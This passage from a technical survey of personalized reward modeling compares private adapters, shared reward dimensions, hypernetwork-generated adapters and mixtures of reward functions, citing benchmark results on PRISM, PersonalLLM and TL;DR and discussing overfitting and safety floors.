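The rank-8 private adapter in the storage example has 4.2 million trainable numbers. A PRISM user supplies perhaps 15 or 20 comparisons, each recording only which of two responses the user preferred. A huge number of adapters would fit all of those choices, including any careless ones, but make different predictions about the next pair, and training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

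*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced PReF, included a separate model per user as a baseline and had to tune it to avoid this. With 5 to 40 answers from a user, training only the final layer, which produces the score, and freezing the rest of the network worked best. Training the rest became worthwhile at 100 answers or more, and then only with a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the final layer's.

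Dong and colleagues started from the pooled reward and fine-tuned it briefly on a new user's choices. On PersonalLLM, the pooled reward scored 74% for new users. Fine-tuning lowered this slightly, to 71%, 73% and 72% with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons. Giving the new user the finished model of the most similar existing user was no better than the pooled reward on average (73% to 75%). Group Preference Optimization reached 83% with 30 comparisons, so the choices contained usable information that fine-tuning failed to extract.

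Rezk and colleagues gave each user a small private scoring network on top of a shared model. On TL;DR, where new users had 100 comparisons each, the method scored 76.8%, about 3 points above the pooled reward. On PRISM, with 14.5 comparisons per new user, it scored below the pooled reward.

Personalized policies overfit in the same way. In *Aplaud* (2026), which adapts the language model itself to each user, training for 10 passes over the data instead of 5 reduced accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% on one dataset and from 65.4% to 64.3% on another. Low-rank adapters don't reliably solve the problem. *FaST* (2025), which trains one policy per user from limited data, tried adapters in place of full fine-tuning partly to limit overfitting. The adapters saved memory but performed about the same as full fine-tuning.

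Average accuracy can hide a worse failure, in which the reward model stops distinguishing between responses for some users. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained a rank-8 reward adapter for each of several dozen people with long writing histories. They trained the adapters on scores rather than comparisons, and each score measured how many words a candidate text shared with what the person had written. They then used each adapter to pick the best of up to 30 candidates.

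On product reviews, the private adapters' scores had a slightly higher average correlation with the true scores than a pooled model's did (0.43 against 0.40), but the adapters picked worse reviews. For a quarter of the 20 users, the correlation was below 0.1 because the adapter gave almost every candidate the same score. This didn't happen to any user with the pooled model. On another task, writing news headlines, Zhang and He found that it happened to users whose candidates all had similar true scores. For these users, guessing the same score every time is nearly as accurate as predicting each score, and a private adapter isn't trained on other users' data that could move it away from that guess.

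Their remedy is to make the adapter predict its own uncertainty, σ², along with the score, μ. The penalty for a true score y becomes

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

so examples the model can't explain get a large σ² and have less influence on μ. Across five writing tasks, this reduced the share of collapsed users from 15% to zero. The formula needs a numerical target y, so it doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, which say who won but not by how much.

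### Borrowing from similar users

A private adapter learns nothing from a second user with the same tastes. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, built a reward model around such borrowing. They start with a network of links between users and the responses they chose or rejected, and pass information along the links. Two people who never judged the same pair can then end up with similar user embeddings, because other users connect them. The embedding selects one of eight expert adapters in each layer, and the model adds it to an adapter that everyone uses:

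Θᵤ = Θ + B₀W₀ + gBⱼWⱼ

Here adapter 0 is the common one, j is the selected expert and g is its weight. In the storage example, nine rank-8 adapters take up about 75 MB in total, however many users there are, and each user adds only an embedding.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated users, who fell into two groups with 8 comparisons each or four groups with 16 each.

| Reward model | Two groups | Four groups |
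|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| *CoPL* | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| *CoPL* with ordinary learned embeddings | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| *CoPL* without the mixture of adapters | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| Separate model per user (10 users per group) | 58.1% | 55.3% |

With four groups, almost all of the gain came from the links between users, and the mixture of adapters added very little. The simulation suits this method well because everyone in a group has the same preferences, so the method can use data from thousands of nearly identical users.

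Choi and colleagues put the separate models at an unusual disadvantage by training them on choices that the link network had predicted for each user, 10% to 15% of which were wrong. A single personalized model trained on everyone's predicted choices scored at most about a point below *CoPL*. Errors that largely cancel out across thousands of users can make a model trained on only one user much worse.

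### Adapters that another network generates

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. It can produce a user's adapter in one step, without training on that user. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create an embedding from a summary of the user's history and a few relevant past items. The hypernetwork takes this embedding and the position of a weight matrix in the model, and outputs both factors of a rank-8 adapter for that matrix. It is trained on the histories of many other users.

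Generating an adapter for each user adapts the policy, not a reward model, and it learns from what people wrote or labelled rather than from comparisons. Tan and colleagues compared this method with training a separate adapter on each test user's own history. Generating adapters was 33 times faster and better on average, with 58.0% accuracy against 56.8% on classification tasks. But the individually trained adapters scored higher on five of the ten tasks, including news categorization (78.1% against 71.6%), so the generator still misses some of the information in people's own data.

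*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the policy, using small models that run on a phone. Training an adapter on the phone would take too much memory, while generating one only requires running the network forwards. On two of three writing tasks, in almost every configuration, more than three quarters of users got a better word-overlap score with generated adapters than with one adapter shared by everybody. The third task, writing titles for scholarly papers, was hard for every method.

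Augenstein and colleagues expect a generator to fail people who are unlike anyone in its training data, and think that only training on the person's own data would help them much. Tan and colleagues ran a similar test by holding out small, isolated clusters of users, and their generator still beat individually trained adapters overall. Going from 10 to 50 clusters of training users improved results, while adding more users made little difference, so the variety of users mattered more than their number. However, a user can have an unusual history without having preferences that oppose the majority's. For the minority user in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the private adapter was clearly better than the model that learned across users.

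For reward models, *Using Context Is Not Enough* computes a user's adapter directly from comparisons. In some of the model's layers, it changes one matrix to

Θᵤ = Θ + ηv(Σ(h⁺ − h⁻))ᵀ

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal activations at the end of a chosen and a rejected response, the sum runs over the user's past comparisons, and η sets the size of the step. The vector v comes from the layer that produces the score and is the same for everyone. This is the common-B adapter at rank one, with v as B and the sum as the user's W. Scoring responses this way was 6 to 10 times faster than fine-tuning for each user. On PersonalLLM it predicted 61.3% of choices, against 58.2% for the method of *One Adapts to Any* and about 49% for a pooled reward, all on a very small base model.

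### What an adapter can change

A low rank limits the number of directions in which an adapter can change a matrix, but not how far the adapter moves the scores or which prompts it affects. An adapter trained only on a user's comparisons of summaries is also active when the reward model scores medical advice or a request for a weapon. The training penalty has no term for those prompts, so nothing keeps their scores close to the frozen model's. This is consistent with the safety loss that Dong and colleagues measured.

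Sharing B doesn't prevent this, because one direction in a layer's output can affect both tone and harmfulness. *Using Context Is Not Enough* proves, for a rank-one adapter on a single layer, that reversing all of a user's past choices exactly reverses the adapter's effect on every reward gap. A user who always picked the harmful response would therefore push the scores towards harm as strongly as the opposite choices would push them towards safety.

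A cap on how far each user's adapter can change the weights would help in principle. Liu and colleagues' theory assumes such a cap, along with a limit L on how quickly the reward changes as the weights change. If no user's weight change is larger than C, no score can move by more than LC, and the gap between two scores can't move by more than 2LC. Any safe response that the frozen model scores more than 2LC above the unsafe one would then still score higher for every user. But their published training procedure takes ordinary gradient steps with no cap, and for a large network it is hard to find an L small enough to make this guarantee useful.

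## Giving each user weights on shared reward dimensions

A per-user adapter has millions of parameters, far more than a few comparisons from that user can determine. Reward factorization fits only a handful of weights per user, one for each of the reward dimensions that all users share, such as brevity.

### From an embedding to a personal score

The reward has the form

r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V wᵤ

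As before, e is the frozen reward model's embedding of the prompt and response, which has 4,096 numbers in LoRe. Multiplying e by the 4,096 × K matrix V gives K scores, one for each reward dimension. The user's weights wᵤ then combine those scores into one reward.

Suppose answers are scored on two dimensions, brevity and formality, and someone asks how to return a faulty kettle. A short, casual answer scores 2 on brevity and 0 on formality. A long, formal one scores 0 on brevity and 3 on formality.

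| | Weights (brevity, formality) | Short, casual answer | Long, formal answer | Reward gap | Chance of picking the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Second user | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | −2.0 | 12% |

The dimension scores are the same for both users, and the weights alone reverse the ranking.

With K = 8 shared reward dimensions and two bytes per weight, each user's weights take up 16 bytes. The weights for a million users take up 16 MB, compared with 8.4 TB for a million private adapters.

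Bose and colleagues took the idea from collaborative ranking, a technique from recommender systems. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and predicts the missing entries by assuming that a few patterns explain all the rows. Here the items are all possible prompts and responses, which are too many to list. LoRe therefore computes an item's scores from its embedding, which also lets it score responses that no user has judged.

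### Learning the dimensions

Nobody has to name the dimensions in advance. LoRe searches for V and every user's weights together, by minimizing

Σᵤ (1/nᵤ) Σ log(1 + exp(−gap))

The inner sum runs over user u's nᵤ comparisons. Dividing by nᵤ gives every user equal influence, however many pairs they judged. Each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues tried values of K from 2 to 50 and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

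Training V and the weights together can go wrong because the model multiplies them, so a bad estimate of one leads to bad estimates of the other. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that PReF's results varied much more between runs when training started from random values. PReF instead arranges the choices in a table of users and response pairs, and gets its starting values from singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table. It also penalizes large user weights to make training more stable.

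Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proposed the same architecture independently and worked out what data it needs. Take m raters who each judge n pairs. For any fixed model, the difference between its average loss on these data and its average loss over the whole population is, roughly, at most proportional to

√((within/n + between)/m)

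"Within" is how much the loss varies across comparisons by the same person, and "between" is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons per rater shrink only the "within" term. With 10,000 comparisons in total, the "between" term is 100 times smaller with 1,000 raters judging 10 pairs each than with 10 raters judging 1,000 each. The bound is lowest with one comparison from each of 10,000 people.

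That advice conflicts with PReF's starting procedure, which needs many people to judge the same pairs.

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on invented users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. They did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own dimensions. With 32 dimensions and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices.

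They also refitted only the last layer of a pooled reward model to each new user, which did no better than the pooled reward itself. Barreto and colleagues conclude that training without user identities produces features that don't capture how people differ. Another possible reason is that a last layer has far more than 32 weights, too many to fit from 10 comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues did recover planted individual preferences from a pooled model's frozen embedding, so such an embedding can contain the needed information. However, they trained their V using data that identified which user had made each choice.

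The best number of dimensions depends on how varied the users are. Barreto and colleagues needed about 32 for their invented users. On PRISM's prompts with simulated choices, PReF gained little beyond six. With real users' comparisons, *One Adapts to Any* found two dimensions slightly better than one, with no noticeable gain beyond two.

### Non-negative and signed weights

LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so they can represent a user who doesn't care about formality but not one who dislikes it. For the latter, V needs another column that rewards casual answers.

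With K = 1, the weights must still sum to one, so every user has a weight of 1 and gets the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe with one dimension on 60 invented users with conflicting tastes and measured a held-out accuracy of 0.509, about chance. Their own method, which allows negative weights, reached 0.890, also with one dimension.

LoRe caught up at K = 2, with 0.888. Its two columns can point in opposite directions, v and −v. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a user the reward direction 0.8v, and swapping the weights gives −0.8v. In general, one extra column makes up for the constraint. Three points can surround any bounded region of a plane, four can surround any bounded region of three-dimensional space, and weights that sum to one can reach everything in between. The constraint therefore reduces expressiveness only slightly once K is larger than the number of ways in which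 users differ. It also limits how far any one user's reward can deviate, which is useful for the safety floor.

Signed weights are risky because, at K = 1, a negative weight reverses every ranking for that user, including the rankings of safe responses over harmful ones. Eldagla and colleagues fitted 200 users five times each on Community Alignment, and the weight was negative in 13 of the 1,000 fits.

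Dropping the constraint also makes the individual columns of V meaningless. In the kettle example, we could replace brevity and formality with their sum and difference. The first user's weights would become 0.5 and 0.3, the second's would become 0.5 and −0.3, and every reward would stay the same. In general, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w, for any invertible K by K matrix R, leaves every prediction unchanged. LoRe's constraint rules out many of these replacements, including the one above, which gives the second user a negative weight.

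A developer who allows signed weights therefore can't tell what "dimension 3" stands for. Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the products Vw̄ and Vwᵤ, the population's and the user's overall scoring directions, which don't depend on the choice of R. Even these products need careful interpretation, because very different vectors can rank responses in nearly the same way. In separate fits to two halves of the Community Alignment users, the two population directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92.

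PReF's developers looked for the main axes along which the K scores vary, then had GPT-4 read the responses at both ends of each axis and describe the difference. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to traits they had built into their simulated users. Real users come with no such list to check the labels against. Language models are also unreliable for defining a reference direction. Eldagla and colleagues had two models write pairs of texts that differed in repetition, and the resulting "repetition" directions were partly opposed (cosine −0.25).

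### Fitting a new user's weights

For a new user, the developer freezes V and fits only the K weights. This is logistic regression, which has no false optima. Lee and colleagues measured a fitting time of about a tenth of a second per user for LoRe and PReF.

Speed doesn't help if there are too few comparisons to determine the weights. Suppose a new user has made only one choice, picking the short, casual kettle answer over the long, formal one. The chosen answer is 2 points higher on brevity and 3 points lower on formality. The user may like brevity, dislike formality, or both. The table shows the weights that four fitting rules produce from this choice, and each rule's prediction for the user's next choice, between two equally long answers, one of them 3 points more formal.

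| Fitting rule | Weights (brevity, formality) | Predicted chance of picking the formal answer |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint or penalty | Grow without limit in the direction (2, −3) | Approaches 0% |
| Non-negative, sum to one (LoRe) | 1, 0 | 50% |
| Penalty for distance from zero (PReF) | 0.28, −0.42 | 22% |
| Penalty for distance from the population's weights, here (1, 1) | 1.38, 0.43 | 79% |

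(Both penalties are half the squared distance.)

After one click, the first rule gives the user an extreme negative weight on formality. LoRe's rule moves to a corner, where all the weight is on brevity. The penalty towards zero still gives formality a negative weight, even though nearly everybody else likes it. The last rule gives this person a higher weight on brevity than most people have and a lower one on formality. That is the best guess for most new users, because most people resemble the population. The penalty stays the same size as comparisons accumulate, so the user's own choices eventually outweigh it.

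Meta Reward Modeling, the method of *One Adapts to Any*, learns the starting point itself. Every user begins with the same weights w₀ and takes one step:

wᵤ = w₀ + α Σ (1 − p)Δ

For each comparison, Δ is the difference in dimension scores between the chosen and the rejected response, and p is the probability the model gave that choice before the step. Choices the model considered unlikely therefore move the weights furthest. In the kettle example, w₀ = (1, 1) gives the short answer a probability of 27%. A step with α = 0.25 moves the weights to (1.37, 0.45), almost the same values as the penalty towards the population produces.

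Training simulates adapting to new users. It takes the step on 10% of a training user's comparisons, measures the loss on the other 90%, and adjusts w₀ and the shared scoring functions to reduce that loss. Users with above-median losses count for more, so that training also accounts for people whose preferences are hard to predict.

On PRISM, accuracy for new users was 64.9% with the learned starting point and 63.1% when each user's weights were trained independently. Lee and colleagues ran a related test on their method, which infers a distribution over each user's weights. When they replaced the prior learned from the population with a generic one centered on zero, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM and from 62.9% to 61.1% on TL;DR.

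The overall gains from Meta Reward Modeling are small. With the same embeddings, it beat the pooled reward by 0.7 points for new PRISM users and by 1.2 points for new TL;DR annotators. Some of that gain may come from better shared dimensions rather than from adapting the weights to each user. A good starting point also can't supply preferences that are missing from the data. In the earlier checks on Community Alignment, new users did no better with their own weights than with the population's.

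### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who can put questions to a new user needs fewer of them. PReF keeps track of what the answers so far have revealed in a K by K matrix,

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

where β is the strength of the penalty on the weights and I is the identity matrix. Each comparison adds information along its own Δ, and adds most when the outcome was uncertain. PReF then asks about the pair with the largest Δ · H⁻¹Δ, which is the pair whose predicted gap could still be furthest off.

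The kettle choice gives some information about the user's weights along the direction (2, −3) but none along (3, 2), so the next question should compare a short, formal answer with a long, casual one. PReF can generate such a pair on demand. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Its developers also tested this on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdocs, using dimensions learned entirely from simulated users. After 15 chosen questions, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

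This evidence from real people is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the gain came from using each person's weights. Each personalized answer was picked from a large pool of revisions of the default answer, and the volunteers might have preferred many of those revisions to the default whatever their weights. Showing each volunteer some answers picked with another volunteer's weights would have tested that.

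### When the dimensions memorize the training pairs

LoRe can overfit even though each user has only a few weights, because V is large. With K = 8, V has 32,768 parameters, and Eldagla and colleagues had only about 27,000 training comparisons from their 200 Community Alignment users. LoRe's accuracy was 0.995 on the training pairs but 0.61 on the test pairs, about 3 points below the unmodified reward model whose embeddings it used.

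Their signed version has as many numbers in V, and scored 0.725 in training and 0.67 in testing. It penalizes the size of the reward directions, whereas they ran LoRe without this penalty. So regularization mattered much more here than the sign of the weights. LoRe with a single dimension, which has less room to memorize, came within half a point of the untouched model.

LoRe's results for new users also changed when other groups ran it:

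| Dataset | Study | Pooled reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| PRISM | *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 59.0% | 61.0% |
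| Reddit TL;DR | *One Adapts to Any* | 67.8% | 68.6% |

The formatting error in LoRe's code affected the original accuracies, so the later rows are more reliable. They show a small gain on TL;DR and none on PRISM. The PersonalLLM result is more surprising, because each simulated user in that dataset is a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller language model instead of using frozen embeddings, which may explain part of the difference.

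In the same experiments, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices on PersonalLLM for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, well below the pooled reward. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to estimating each new user's weights in isolation. LoRe also estimates weights this way but lost less than a point on new users, perhaps because its constraint limits each new user's reward to a blend of the learned columns.

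### Preferences that the dimensions leave out

If V contains only brevity and formality, two answers that differ only in humor get the same score from every user, and neither different weights nor more comparisons can change that. In general, a user's reward can express only the part of their taste that lies in the span of V's columns, which is the set of all weighted sums of those columns. The PReF paper suggests this limit as a reason for the indifferent volunteers, since its dimensions came from only seven traits, such as politeness and enthusiasm.

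The shared dimensions are most likely to miss rare preferences. Suppose a preference splits the population in half, and a new dimension would let the model predict the relevant choices with 90% confidence instead of 50%. The average penalty on those comparisons would fall by about 0.37. If only 1% of users hold strong views and everyone else is indifferent, it would fall by about 0.004. Training will therefore use a limited number of dimensions for the more common disagreements. Choosing K by average accuracy doesn't help, because the rare dimension would raise that average by only 0.4 percentage points.

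Raising K until every rare preference has its own dimension brings back the problem of separate models. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many dimensions, the shared model can effectively become a separate reward model for each rater, and then it is of little help for a new user.

Giving hard-to-predict users more weight in training helps only slightly. In *One Adapts to Any*, it raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Much of this group's shortfall may be due to chance, since with 15 test comparisons per user, the lowest-scoring tenth would score about 43% even if the model were equally accurate for everybody. The pull towards the population's weights also means that users with unusual tastes need more comparisons before their weights reflect those tastes.

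A developer who knows about a rare need, such as answers that work well with a screen reader, can add a hand-written dimension for it, which adds one weight per user. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding dimensions for agreed standards such as factuality and safety in the same way. A user's fitted weight on a safety dimension can still be zero or negative, so adding the dimension does not by itself maintain the safety floor.

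## Mixing a small set of reward functions

A mixture blends a few complete reward functions and suits a population with a few types of people. A user who matches none of the types gets a reward function fitted to other people.

### Prototypes and ideal points

PAL, a competitor in several of the earlier comparisons, gives every user an ideal response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, train a network f that turns each prompt and response into a point in a shared space. The reward falls with the squared distance from the user's ideal:

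r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵤ)‖², where aᵤ = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The points p₁ to p_K are prototypes that all users share. Each user has only K weights of their own, which are non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose f measures length in hundreds of words, and the two prototypes have ideal lengths of 100 and 600 words. A user with weights 0.6 and 0.4 has an ideal length of 300 words, and scores answers of 100, 300 and 600 words at −4, 0 and −9. A single weight on length could not express this preference, because it must always favor longer answers or always favor shorter ones. Blending the two prototypes' scores in the same proportions gives −10, −6 and −15. Each of these is 6 lower than the user's score, so the reward gaps between answers are the same. Whenever f is linear, blending ideal points amounts to blending the prototypes' reward functions.

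Chen and colleagues also built a version that uses similarity instead of distance and lets the prototypes vary with the prompt. They tested it on a variant of Reddit TL;DR with preferences set by a rule, so that the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority always prefers the shorter one. Each new user supplied ten comparisons.

| Model | Users in the training data | New users |
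|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Li and colleagues' user embeddings | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL with two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The embedding method doesn't use a new user's comparisons, so the 36-point gap mostly measures the value of using them at all. A strict length rule is also about the easiest preference to detect.

For the distance version with a linear f, Chen and colleagues prove that a new user's extra loss is at most about

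√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

without constants, where D is the size of the embedding, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons per user. More training users shrink the first term. The second depends on K and not on D, so a new user needs ten times as many comparisons with 20 prototypes as with two.

Real choices showed less evidence of separate groups of people. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL needed only one prototype to beat the previous best reward model. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict rubrics lead annotators in such datasets to choose alike. When they added color filters to the images and simulated one group that likes red tones and another that likes blue, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, against 75.4% for a single reward.

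### Sorting users into groups

A stricter assumption is that each user belongs to exactly one group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, find the groups by expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. Put each user in the group whose reward function makes that user's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each group's reward function to the choices of its current members.

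They tried this on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups with different tastes. After the fourth round, every user was in the right group.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, replace all-or-nothing assignment with soft assignment, which gives each user a probability of belonging to each group. That probability is proportional to the group's size times the product of the probabilities that the group's reward function gives to the user's choices. If two groups are equally large, and one group's function gives each of a user's three choices a probability of 0.8 while the other's gives 0.4, the products are 0.512 and 0.064, so the user belongs to the first group with probability 0.89. The user's comparisons then count with weight 0.89 when the developer refits the first function and 0.11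 for the second. After ten such choices the odds would be about 1,000 to 1, so soft assignment matters mainly for users with little data.

Chidambaram and colleagues train one policy per group. They calculate a response's reward from how much training has raised its probability, so they need no separate reward models. They tested the method on 1,500 simulated users whose answers to opinion questions followed the frequencies that polls had found in four countries.

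| Country (share of users) | One policy for everyone | Learned groups | Country known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15%) | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia (20%) | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico (30%) | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan (35%) | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained almost 3 points, but the average over countries rose by only half a point. Even training on the true country labels added only one point. The figures for learned groups are also slightly too high, because they use the best learned policy for each country and so exclude any errors in assigning individual users to groups.

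Grouping users works only if the data links several choices to the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one choice between two responses, it may be impossible to identify the groups, even with infinitely many users. For example, suppose half the users score a long answer 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, while the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. The table compares this population with one in which nobody cares about length.

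| Answers on offer | Two opposed groups | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Long, medium, short | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Having each user choose among three answers separates the two cases, because the opposed groups rarely pick the middle one. In general, one such choice per user is enough if rewards are linear in known features, the responses vary widely, and users' tastes don't affect which responses they see.

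One simulation had two exactly opposite personalities and a single choice from each user. Having users choose among three options instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% for one personality and 55.0% for the other to 58.4% for both. Training with the true personality labels and plenty of data gave 76% and 77%, so a third option helps but doesn't replace more data on each person.

Forced choices also make disagreement harder to interpret, because someone with no preference still has to pick an option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, answers that don't fit a choice between two options, or both. The earlier test, which compares a user's own reward with another user's, also works for groups and can show whether a learned group reflects lasting preferences.

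### Adding a router

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn a mixture from such data by letting the weights depend on the prompt. A frozen reward model supplies the embedding, each expert is a single linear scoring layer on top, and a small router network turns the prompt into K weights, πₖ(x). Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

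r(x, y) = π₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x) r_K(x, y)

The obvious way to train this is to apply the Bradley–Terry rule to the gap in the total, but that pushes all the experts in the same direction. Shen and colleagues apply the rule to each expert separately and then average the probabilities:

loss = −log Σₖ πₖ(x) / (1 + exp(−gapₖ))

Suppose two experts have equal weights, and their gaps in favor of the chosen response are +1 and −3. Their weighted total has a gap of −1, and the ordinary loss pushes each expert's gap upward with a strength of 0.37. The expert-level loss pushes the first expert's gap upward with a strength of 0.25 and the second's with only 0.06, so the second expert can keep representing people who would have picked the other response.

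Shen and colleagues tested this on RPR, a dataset in which every comparison comes with a criterion, such as clarity or humor, and the preferred response can change with the criterion. They hid the criteria during the first stage of training. Two of the ten experts came out as near opposites:

| | Clarity | Scientific rigor | Factual accuracy | Storytelling | Linguistic creativity | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
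| Pooled reward | 47% | 33% | 42% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Expert 4 | 100% | 95% | 96% | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| Expert 8 | 28% | 21% | 31% | 88% | 95% | 95% |

Seven of the other eight experts roughly resemble one of these two, so the ten mostly represent a single division between precise and imaginative answers.

### Routing by prompt and routing by user

A mixture whose router sees only the prompt is still a pooled reward, however many experts it has, because every user gets the same weights for a given prompt. The router can favor one expert for poems and another for tax questions, but if two people ask for the same poem and want different things, the mixture scores each response the same for both.

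| What sets the weights | What differs between users | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The proportions, which stay the same for every prompt | PAL; groups found by expectation–maximization |
| The prompt | Nothing | MiCRo after its first stage |
| The prompt and information about the user | The proportions, which can also change with the prompt | MiCRo after its second stage |

In MiCRo's second stage, Shen and colleagues freeze the experts, add a written criterion to each prompt and retrain the router on 50 comparisons per criterion. For each comparison, they multiply each expert's weight by pₖ^(1/τ), where pₖ is the probability that expert k assigned to the correct choice. They then rescale the weights to sum to one and train the router to output them. With τ = 1, this is the calculation used for the group probabilities above. They set τ to 0.001 or less, so if one expert assigned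 the correct choice a probability of 0.8 and another assigned it 0.4, practically all of their combined weight goes to the first.

The model's accuracy on RPR was 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for the pooled reward. On HelpSteer2, where people rated responses on five criteria such as correctness and verbosity, the gain was only 2 points (78.3% compared with 76.3%). In both tests the model received the criterion in words, so the results show that it can follow a stated preference but don't test whether it can infer one from a person's choices.

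### Experts that turn out alike

The expert-level loss permits experts to differ but doesn't require them to. If two equally weighted experts give a choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the loss is the same as if both had given 0.5. RPR contains reversed preferences by design, which helps to make the experts differ. With more ordinary data, they may remain similar.

Wang and colleagues checked this by training three mixtures with the same architecture and data but different training objectives. Besides an ordinary mixture and MiCRo, which has a penalty that favors even routing, they trained a sparse mixture with three extra terms in its loss:

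- A sparsity term penalizes spreading one prompt's weight over many experts.
- A balance term penalizes leaving some experts unused across a batch of prompts.
- A diversity term penalizes correlation between different experts' reward gaps.

The data came from Reddit forums on academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, and each mixture had five experts. An expert's purity is the share of its 50 highest-weighted prompts that belong to its main topic. Specialization is an expert's accuracy on its main topic minus the average accuracy of the experts on that topic.

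| | Pooled reward | Ordinary mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Routing entropy (1 = equal weights, 0 = one expert) | – | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between experts | – | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Purity | – | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialization, in points | – | −0.4 | +0.2 | +5.6 |

The ordinary mixture and MiCRo gave every expert almost the same weight on every prompt, and their experts were hardly better on their own topics than on the other experts' topics. The sparse mixture separated all four topics without topic labels, but it was 2 to 3 points less accurate than the other mixtures and slightly less accurate than the pooled reward. Most of the gap with the other mixtures came from academic and professional questions, where the router often failed to favor the best expert. With 20 experts on a broader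 dataset, the sparse mixture was only 1 point less accurate than the ordinary one, and its specialization was 15.1 points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary mixture.

Those 20 experts specialize in kinds of request, such as competition mathematics, summarizing a text, or help with something illegal or harmful, rather than in types of people. Adaptation therefore has to represent a person's taste by combining experts in different subjects. A user's router could give less weight to the expert on illegal or harmful requests, which matters for the safety floor.

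Retraining only the router can work surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues froze the experts in the mixtures trained on the broader dataset and retrained the router on 50 comparisons for each of seven RPR criteria, with each criterion standing in for a user.

| | Before | After 50 comparisons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 43.9% | 53.5% | +9.6 points |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | +9.4 |
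| Sparse mixture | 46.3% | 72.1% | +25.8 |

Five comparisons were enough for a gain of about 14 points. The other two mixtures gained less because their experts all rank responses in much the same way, so reweighting them changes little.

The size of the sparse mixture's advantage over the ordinary one depends on the setting. With a different base model, the sparse mixture scored 80.2% and the ordinary one 65.9%. With Chatbot Arena training data instead, they scored 79.2% and 78.7%. On five simulated PersonalLLM users, adaptation raised the sparse mixture from 91.6% to 94.1% and lowered the ordinary one from 93.5% to 92.7%, so the adapted sparse mixture was only 0.6 points ahead of the unadapted ordinary one. None of these adaptation tests used an individual real person's choices.

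Sparse routing can also cause the router to send every prompt to the same expert. This happened in all six runs that Wang and colleagues made with the sparsity term but no balance term. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since those six runs scored 70% to 71%, as well as most of the others. Purity can also mislead, because the run with the highest purity in the series, 92%, relied almost entirely on one expert.

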